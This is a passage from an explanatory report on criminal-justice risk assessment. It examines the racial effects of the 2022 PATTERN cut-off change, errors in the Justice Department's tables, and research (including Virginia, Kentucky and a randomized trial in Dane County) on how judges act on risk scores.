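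The new bands took effect on 7 May 2022, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*. The "old" bands in the table are those the consultants had proposed for version 1.3. Until May 2022, the Bureau of Prisons used a corrected form of the previous version, in which the low band for men ran from 9 to 30. The department's projections isolate the effect of the cut-off by comparing two cut-offs on the same set of scores. They do not describe everything that changed for prisoners that May, because the points changed too.

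### The projected effect on men

The department applied both the old and new bands to men released in the 2016 and 2017 fiscal years. The overall share in the minimum and low bands rose from 44.0% under the old bands to 55.2% under the new ones. The next table gives the shares by group, with ratios calculated from them.

| Men, general scale | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
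| Lower-risk share, old (%) | 55.7 | 31.7 | 51.0 | 21.7 | 70.0 |
| Lower-risk share, new (%) | 65.2 | 43.1 | 64.4 | 33.8 | 78.9 |
| Lower-risk ratio (white ÷ group), old | | 1.76 | 1.09 | 2.57 | 0.80 |
| Lower-risk ratio, new | | 1.51 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Higher-risk ratio (group ÷ white), old | | 1.54 | 1.11 | 1.77 | 0.68 |
| Higher-risk ratio, new | | 1.64 | 1.02 | 1.90 | 0.61 |

The gap between the shares of white and Black men in the lower bands narrows only slightly, from 24.0 to 22.1 percentage points. White men were 1.76 times as likely as Black men to be in the lower bands under the old cut-off and are 1.51 times as likely under the new one. But Black men, who were 1.54 times as likely as white men to be in the higher bands, are now 1.64 times as likely. When a tool places fewer people in the higher bands, the first ratio tends to fall and the second to rise.

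The department emphasised a third comparison, in which the number of Black men in the lower bands grows by 36% and the number of white men by 17%. Much of the larger relative gain for Black men comes from their lower starting point. In the higher bands, the number of white men falls by 21% and the number of Black men by 17%.

For time credits, the most informative of these figures is the gap between White and Black men. If every man in the lower bands earned the five extra days for each 30 days of programmes, White men would average 1.1 more extra days than Black men under the new cut-off, compared with 1.2 more under the old one. The change helps many Black prisoners but does little to narrow the gap.

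Raising the cut-off nearly eliminated the gap between Hispanic and white men and brought both ratios close to one, because more than 13% of Hispanic men scored between 33 and 39, compared with 9.5% of white men. The changes were smaller among women. The share in the lower bands rose from 79.0% to 83.7% for white women and from 73.9% to 79.4% for Black women.

### A misprint in the department's table

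The U.S. Department of Justice printed the new white-to-Black ratio for men as 1.42, although its own percentages give 1.51. The other new ratios for men are also wrong, with 1.00 instead of 1.01 for Hispanic men, 1.70 instead of 1.93 for Native American men, and 0.84 instead of 0.83 for Asian men. The old ratios for men and all the ratios for women are correct.

All four errors make the groups look more alike than they are. The department also printed a reoffending rate of 73.1% for men in the medium and high bands combined, but the rates for the two bands, weighted by their size, give 71.4%. A higher cut-off would have moved all of these figures in the direction of the errors. Perhaps someone calculated them for a more lenient option and did not update them after the department chose the final cut-off, but the department has not confirmed this.

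Later reviews did not correct the error either. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) cites the table as evidence that disparities improved for almost every group. The institute's next review, however, contains data that support the recalculated figure. Of the men released in the 2019 fiscal year, 62.0% of white men and 41.0% of Black men fell in the lower bands under the new cut-off, a ratio of 1.51.

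### How risky were the men who crossed the line?

To show that the change was safe, the U.S. Department of Justice reported that men in the new minimum and low bands had a projected reoffending rate of 28.1%. This is the share of men in those bands, among people released in 2016 and 2017, who were rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years. The rate was 26.1% among those whose convictions did not exclude them from the credits.

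The whole group's average reoffending rate is a poor measure of the effect of moving its boundary, because most of these men were already in the lower bands. The National Institute of Justice's figures imply a rate of about 23% under the old cut-off. For the average to rise to 28.1%, about 49% of the men who scored between 33 and 39, some 7,800 men in those two release groups, must have reoffended.

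In the institute's models, each extra point on the men's general scale raised the odds of reoffending by about 6%. On that basis, the change moved the cut-off from a risk of roughly 44% to roughly 54%. Under the cost formula, an official would choose the old cut-off if he considered missing a reoffender somewhat worse than wrongly flagging a prisoner, and the new one if he considered it slightly less bad. The department did not justify the change in these terms. The harms from each error also differ from those at a bail hearing, because everyone scored here has been convicted and will usually be released eventually.

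The department relied on the violent scale, whose cut-offs did not change, to limit the danger. On that scale, a man with 8 to 24 points is in the low band, and the medium band starts at 25. A man's overall band is the higher of his general and violent bands, so a man who scores 25 on the violent scale is still flagged however low his general score is. In the 2016 and 2017 groups, 6.9% of men in the lower two violent bands were rearrested for a violent offence.

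Raising the general cut-off made this override affect a larger share of men. Under the old bands, it changed the outcome for only 1.3% of men, according to the National Institute of Justice. Under the new bands, it changed the outcome for 4.5% of the men released in fiscal 2019, since 52.0% were in the lower bands on the general scale but only 47.5% were in the lower bands on both scales. The projected 55.2% therefore overstates how many men would qualify, even before accounting for the excluded convictions.

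The override may also reduce the gain for Black men. On the violent scale, 56% of Black men released in fiscal 2019 were in the medium or high band, compared with 35% of white men. The department's projections by race cover only the general scale, so they do not show how many of the Black men who fell below the new general cut-off were still flagged because of their violent score.

### What moving one line could not fix

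Changing the cut-offs does not change anyone's score. If Black prisoners reoffend less often than white prisoners with the same score, that difference will remain. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged this, writing that the change "will not directly correct the racial differential prediction rates" in PATTERN.

The National Institute of Justice's 2021 review found differential prediction, a failure of calibration between groups, on PATTERN's general scales. The scales overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, and underpredicted it by Native American prisoners. Some of the differences were small, and they were not statistically significant in every release group.

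Averages can understate the problem at the cut-offs, where it matters most. The tool overpredicted Black women's reoffending by about 6 percentage points on average in the 2014 and 2015 release groups. At a score of 35, where the medium band used to start, about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with 44% of Black and Hispanic women, a difference of about 10 points.

The institute also calculated how many points would remove the differences. On the men's general scale, using the same release groups, it would have had to subtract 1.4 points for Black men, 3.4 for Hispanic men and 13.5 for Asian men, and add 15.2 for Native American men. Raising the cut-off by seven points for everyone treats Native American men, whose risk the scale already understates, the same as Asian men, whose risk it overstates. Adjusting scores by race would raise the same legal objections as race-specific cut-offs,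 and the department limited itself to considering "all legally permissible options".

The violent scale errs in the opposite direction for Black men, who were rearrested for violence 4 to 5 percentage points more often than white men with the same score. Making both scales equally accurate for each race would therefore count against Black men on the violent scale and help them on the other.

### Criticism and the department's replies

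In September 2022 the department held two sessions with outside critics and specialists from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center for Justice, the Sentencing Project, defence lawyers' organisations and several universities. Melissa Hamilton, who had reanalysed the Broward data, also took part. The National Institute of Justice summarised their advice collectively, so it is not clear which recommendations came from the ACLU.

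The critics urged the department to consider counting new convictions instead of arrests, to be more open about the tool, and to add more factors that prisoners can change. They also suggested giving old offences less weight over time and reconsidering the use of several overlapping measures of prison misconduct. Their objections were to the score's inputs and the definition of reoffending, which a new cut-off does not change.

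The department had already made similar concessions before it put PATTERN into use in 2020, when it removed age at first arrest and voluntary surrender to custody, two items thought to worsen racial disparities. It also agreed to explore measuring recidivism by reconvictions instead of rearrests. The Bureau of Prisons announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, in September 2023 to collect reconviction data, but a year later the National Institute of Justice did not know when the data would be ready. Using convictions would exclude arrests that don't lead to a conviction, though differences in charging and plea bargaining could still affect the results.

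In its broader reply, the institute distinguishes differential impact from differential prediction. It uses the first term for unequal shares in the higher bands, and does not regard them as proof of bias, much as Corbett-Davies and Goel do not regard unequal error rates as proof of bias. It does regard differential prediction as a form of bias, and describes it as its leading concern about PATTERN. On this view, the 2022 change addressed the less serious complaint. A prisoner just above the cut-off might reasonably disagree, since the cut-off determines when he can go home.

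Conservatives worried instead about public safety. Before the change, the Heritage Foundation's *The First Step Act’s Risk and Needs Assessment Program* warned the department against using PATTERN to cut the prison population at the public's risk. Men who crossed the cut-off had roughly even odds of reoffending, which gives this objection some force. But the violent scale and the excluded convictions count against it, as does the broad outcome measure, which includes any rearrest, however minor.

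### What later reviews found

The August 2024 review is the best check on the projections because it applies the new bands to 40,293 people released in fiscal 2019. Among men in the minimum and low bands on the general scale, 27.2% reoffended within three years, close to the projected 28.1%. Among men in the lower bands on the violent scale, 7.8% were rearrested for violence, slightly more than the projected 6.9%.

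Everyone in the review left prison before PATTERN came into use, and the institute calculated their scores afterwards from old records. The bands sorted this later group of prisoners much as expected. But the review included nobody who had benefited from the change, so it cannot show whether earlier release, or the extra programmes that credits encourage, affected reoffending.

The next table compares the men's error rates with those for fiscal 2017 releases under the old cut-off. Each cell gives the figure for white men first, then Black men. The cut-off does not explain every difference between the two sets of rates, because they come from different groups of prisoners.

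| Men, general scale | Old line, released 2017 | New line, released 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.24, 0.50 | 0.19, 0.41 |
| False negative rate | 0.28, 0.14 | 0.37, 0.23 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.72, 0.66 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.78, 0.75 | 0.74, 0.72 |

The new cut-offs flagged fewer non-reoffenders of both races, and the racial gap in the share flagged narrowed from 26 to 22 percentage points. Black non-reoffenders were still about twice as likely as white ones to be flagged. The gap in false negative rates hardly changed. The gap in positive predictive values grew from 2 to 6 percentage points, so a flag became a weaker sign of future reoffending for Black men than for white men.

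That last change is consistent with the growth in overprediction. The reoffending rates of white and Black men with the same score on the general scale differed by less than 1 percentage point for releases in 2014 and 2015, 2 points in 2016, 3 in 2017 and more than 6 in 2019. Changes in arrest patterns may explain part of the trend. For women, the difference between white and Black reoffending rates reached almost 8 points in 2019, but that problem was already present in the data used to build the tool.

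Among men placed in the lower bands, 53% of Native American men reoffended, compared with 26% of white men and 28% of Black men. The 53% figure is based on only 493 people, but the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

The institute expected its next review, of people released in fiscal 2020, to be the first to include prisoners whom staff had scored with PATTERN before release. It also warned that the pandemic and changes in policing after the unrest of summer 2020 would make the results hard to interpret. In November 2025, the Federal Bureau of Prisons still listed the 2023 review first among its revalidation reports. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn tested the tool in a journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (2025), but this is not an independent check because Labrecque and Hester also conducted the official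 reviews.

Individual points still matter to prisoners. In a 2026 case before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, a man asked to receive credits as if he were low risk. He argued that two points for a history of violence had kept him out of the low band.

Resch (2026), in *Six Years of the First Step Act*, described gains in treatment but persistent disparities in the government's data for 2024. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) set up a First Step Act office, whose duties include overseeing time-credit calculations and evaluating how well the programmes work. The announcement did not mention any change to PATTERN or its cut-offs.

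## Studies of what courts do when a score crosses a cut-off

Federal prison rules tie time credits directly to a prisoner's PATTERN risk band, but in court a high-risk flag usually goes to a judge, who can ignore it. A false positive then harms a defendant only if the judge would have decided differently without the flag.

Many fairness calculations assume that courts detain everyone above the cut-off. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) calculated in *Code is law* that a judge who jailed everyone with a score of 4 or more would wrongly jail 577 of 1,440 Broward defendants (40%). They state this assumption openly, but only court records can show how closely real judges follow a score.

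### From a flag to a decision

Suppose judges detain a share d₁ of flagged people and a share d₀ of everyone else, and cannot tell which of the people with the same flag will reoffend. In a group with false positive rate F, the share of non-reoffenders they detain is then

d₀ + F × (d₁ − d₀)

This equals the false positive rate only if judges detain everyone who is flagged and no one else, and in practice they don't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies bail decisions in a court system where an algorithm recommends release or detention. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

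The next table applies those rates to the Broward false positive rates at a cut-off of 5. The last row uses invented rates that differ by race.

| How judges respond to the flag | Black non-reoffenders detained | White non-reoffenders detained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They detain everyone flagged and no one else | 45% | 23% | 21 points |
| They detain 46% of flagged people and 12% of the rest | 27% | 20% | 7 points |
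| They detain 50% of flagged Black people, 40% of flagged white people and 12% of the rest | 29% | 19% | 10 points |

Overrides shrink the gap by two thirds if judges make them evenly, but by only half in the last row. Assuming that judges cannot pick out the people who would not reoffend is a simplification, but it may be roughly right, since Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

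Hell Gate, a New York news site, describes a Data Collaborative for Justice study of a tool that predicts whether defendants will return to court. In the study, New York City judges departed from the tool's guidance more often for Black and Hispanic people, and jailed people who would probably have come back.

### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

The difference between 46% and 12% does not measure the effect of the recommendation, because people whom an algorithm recommends for detention tend to have worse records, and judges would have detained many of them anyway. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges made harsher decisions for people with higher scores even when they had not seen the scores.

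Regression discontinuity can separate the effect of a risk label on judges' decisions from the effect of the person's record. On a fine-grained scale, people just below and just above a cut-off are nearly alike, but only those above it are flagged. The researcher fits one line to decisions below the cut-off and another to those above it, then measures the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Risk rises gradually with the score, so it cannot explain a sudden jump in detention at that point. The method is unreliable if staff can adjust scores to move people across the cut-off, or if something else also changes there. It also measures the label's effect only for people close to the cut-off.

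In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. The guidelines recommended diversion from jail or prison for people who scored below a cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people who received it.

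If a flag changed decisions in Broward by the same 6 points, the 21-point gap in false positive rates would add only 1.3 points to the racial gap in detention. This is a rough estimate at best, because it applies an effect measured at one cut-off to everyone above it. Judges may react more strongly to extreme scores. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, a 2022 interview study of judges using a pretrial tool, one judge described deferring to the tool's suggestion when scores were very high or very low. Another judge "pretty much disregarded the risk scores" and looked at the facts behind them.

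### Bail decisions in Broward County

The COMPAS scale suits this method because, as Jabri notes, Broward judges see the decile score and risk band but not the raw score. A researcher who knows each defendant's norm group can therefore compare people whose raw scores fall just either side of the boundary between deciles 4 and 5, where the label changes from "low" to "medium". Comparing everyone who scored 4 with everyone who scored 5 would be cruder, since those who scored 5 reoffended somewhat more often.

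Moving from 4 to 5 changes both the number and the band, from low to medium, while moving from 5 to 6 changes only the number. If judges respond mainly to the word "medium", detention should rise sharply between 4 and 5 and hardly change between 5 and 6. If they respond to the number, it should rise at both steps. ProPublica's cut-off of 5 fits judges' behaviour better if they respond mainly to the band than if they respond to the number.

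According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, a 2018 study by the economist Bo Cowgill found that Broward judges sometimes use COMPAS scores to guide bail decisions. The study also found that longer time in jail before trial affects what happens to defendants later, including whether they reoffend.

The second finding complicates every error rate calculated from these data, because the score can influence the outcome that researchers use to judge it. If a high score leads to detention and detention prevents a crime, the defendant counts as a false positive, although the prediction was right. If detention instead makes him lose his job and he later steals, he counts as a true positive, although he might not have reoffended if he had been released.

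The distortion from crimes prevented in custody is probably modest in Broward. Jabri found that most defendants spent fewer than ten days in jail, a small part of a two-year follow-up. Any lasting effect of those days on work or family is harder to account for. Jabri adjusted for time in jail but warned that this could remove part of the score's influence, since the score may have affected how long people stayed.

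### Kentucky's recommended default

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011 the state became one of the first to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, as The Intercept (2020) reports. From that June, judges received a recommendation of lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk defendants, while the risk predictions stayed the same.

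The economist Alex Albright used this change to study judges' decisions in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) and later papers. Albright measured the difference in decisions between the highest moderate scores and the lowest high scores, before and after June 2011, and subtracted the earlier difference from the later one. A plain regression discontinuity would use only the difference after June 2011. It would mix the effect of the new recommendation with the effect of the words "moderate" and "high", which judges could already see before the change. In an invented example, if lenient bail were 5 percentage points more common on the moderate side before the change and 17 points more common after it, the recommendation would account for 12 points.

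In the 2024 version of the work, Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 50% in cases near the cut-off. Information about risk cannot explain this increase, because judges had the same information before. Albright suggests that judges who follow an official recommendation to release someone are less open to blame if that person commits a serious crime. Judges in Virginia similarly told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing a person who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up one who would not have reoffended.

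The policy had only a small effect across the state. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. An auditor who assumed that everyone below the high-risk band was released would have been wrong about a third of them.

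These figures do not contradict Albright's. A 50% increase near the cut-off can be a small number of cases, especially if lenient bail was previously uncommon there. Lenient bail and release are also different outcomes, because some defendants would have gone home anyway by paying cash bail.

Judges who depart from a default can also create racial disparities that the scores alone would not. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a *Kentucky Law Journal* article, attributes disparities in Kentucky's courts to risk assessment tools and suggests that the state might overhaul its algorithm. An overhaul would help if the scores or the cut-offs cause the disparities, but it would do little if judges follow the lenient default more readily for one group than for another with the same score.

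### Before and after a tool arrives

Outcomes can jump in one direction at a cut-off while the policy moves them in the other direction overall. Virginia also adopted a risk score for people convicted of sex offences, and a score above a cut-off only allowed longer sentences. As intended, people just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration and sentence lengths for sex offences fell overall after the state adopted the score. Judges apparently became more lenient with people who scored low, which a comparison of people near the cut-off could not detect.

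Stevenson and Doleac measured the wider effect by comparing how sentences changed for people who were and were not eligible for a risk assessment. For nonviolent felonies, the overall change in incarceration was close to zero, because judges had shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

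The same study provides the most direct test of the assumption that every flagged defendant is detained. Defendants under 23 tend to have high risk scores, and Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points, because judges regard youth as a reason for leniency. Young defendants' sentences would have lengthened by 53% relative to those of older defendants, but the actual relative increase was 12%. A fairness calculation that assumed full compliance would have exaggerated the harm to young people about fourfold.

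Judicial discretion did not protect Black defendants in the same way. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the low-risk recommendation. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An auditor who relied on the false positive gap and assumed that these judges treated defendants with the same score alike would have underestimated the disparity.

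In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues used more than 10,000 court records from Broward County to compare how often sentences included confinement before and after the county introduced COMPAS. People whom COMPAS rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before, and people it rated high risk were much more likely to be. Confinement fell for both Black and white people, but the gap between them widened because the two groups' scores differed.

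This result is closer than Virginia's to the standard fairness calculation, since higher scores for Black defendants did lead to a wider gap in confinement. But the calculation would miss the fall in confinement for both groups, which came from the many people COMPAS did not flag. The comparison depends on the model Bahl and colleagues used to decide who was comparable, and other changes in the county's courts over the same years could have contributed to the result.

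Sloan, Naufal and Caspers reduce that last problem in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* by comparing people booked into jail in a Texas county just before and just after it adopted a risk score. This is a regression discontinuity in which the cut-off is a date. Detention fell and release without a cash payment became more common, mainly among poor defendants. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, but nonviolent reoffending may have risen slightly. The design measures the effect of the whole policy in its first months, but it cannot show which scores or bands changed judges' decisions.

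### The Dane County trial

The strongest design randomizes which judges' decisions a score can influence. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they describe as the first randomized trial of a risk score in real court cases, which tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin.

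The PSA uses age and eight facts about criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A separate set of rules combines these with other considerations, such as the charge, to recommend either a signature bond (a promise to return, with no payment) or a cash bond. Staff calculated the PSA in every case but gave the judge a printout only if the last digit of the case number was even.

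The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analysis covers 1,891 people from the trial's first year, each followed for 12 months. The percentages below come from the counts in that analysis.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bond up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% |
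| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Showing judges the PSA made almost no difference to their decisions on average. For signature bonds, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so the trial rules out a large overall effect but not one as large as Kentucky's 4-point rise in release. An average near zero could also hide changes that cancel out. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that judges became more lenient towards women and stricter with men who posed a higher risk. The share given signature bonds was 79% without the PSA and 84% with it for women, and 74% without it and 72% with it for men. Chance could have produced a difference of that size.

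Showing judges the PSA had little measured effect on racial differences. Among men, white defendants were 4.5 percentage points more likely than non-white defendants to get a signature bond when the judge did not see the PSA, and 3.3 points more likely when the judge did. The margin of error on that change is about 9 points, so these data could only have revealed a large effect.

If seeing the PSA in some cases taught judges to assess risk as it does in their other cases too, the comparison would understate its influence. Imai and colleagues checked for such spillovers and report evidence against them.

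The trial also shows that people given cash bail are not always detained. Of the 262 people given a smaller cash bond, 87 (about a third) later missed a court date, so at least that many must have been free at some point. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later paper on the same trial, also notes that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail does not determine whether someone is released. An auditor who wants to count people wrongly detained needs jail records as well as scores and bail orders.

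Imai and colleagues judged whether the PSA improved decisions by dividing defendants according to what would have happened under each decision. "Safe" defendants would commit no new crime whether detained or released, "preventable" ones would commit one only if released, and "risky" ones would commit one either way. A helpful tool should lead judges to release more safe defendants and detain more preventable ones. Nobody can observe which group a detained defendant belongs to, so the researchers estimated it from age, sex, race and criminal history. They also tested how the results would change if judges knew something relevant that the data omitted, such as a defendant's ties to the area.

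On these estimates, the PSA's recommendations are too severe unless a county considers a missed court date or a new crime very harmful. This concerns where the recommendation's cut-offs should be, but the trial did not test other cut-offs. It randomised whether the judge saw the PSA, and the printout used the same rules in every case. No case was decided by the PSA alone, so the 2024 paper sets out a method for comparing judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone, using only assumptions that the trial's design guarantees.

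### Changing the PSA's rules safely

Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), asked whether Dane County's data could support better scoring and recommendation rules. This is difficult because the PSA follows fixed rules, so two people with the same record always get the same score. If a certain record triggers the violence flag, the data contain nobody with that record and no flag. Evaluating a different cut-off therefore requires predicting how judges and defendants would respond to a combination that has never occurred.

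The method selects the rule with the best worst-case result across the range of responses that the data and some explicit assumptions allow. It changes the existing rule only where the evidence is strong enough that a worse result is unlikely. It also keeps the rules simple enough for a court to publish, and takes judges' habits and defendants' ability to pay bail as given.

They found that the PSA could safely classify some people as lower risk, provided that the weight given to a new violent crime was low enough. As with the cut-offs for COMPAS, the answer depends on how a county weighs a crime against a needless restriction. But here the weights apply to outcomes after a judge has seen the recommendation and made a decision, so a lower classification that judges ignored would bring no benefit, even if it improved the tool's false positive rate.
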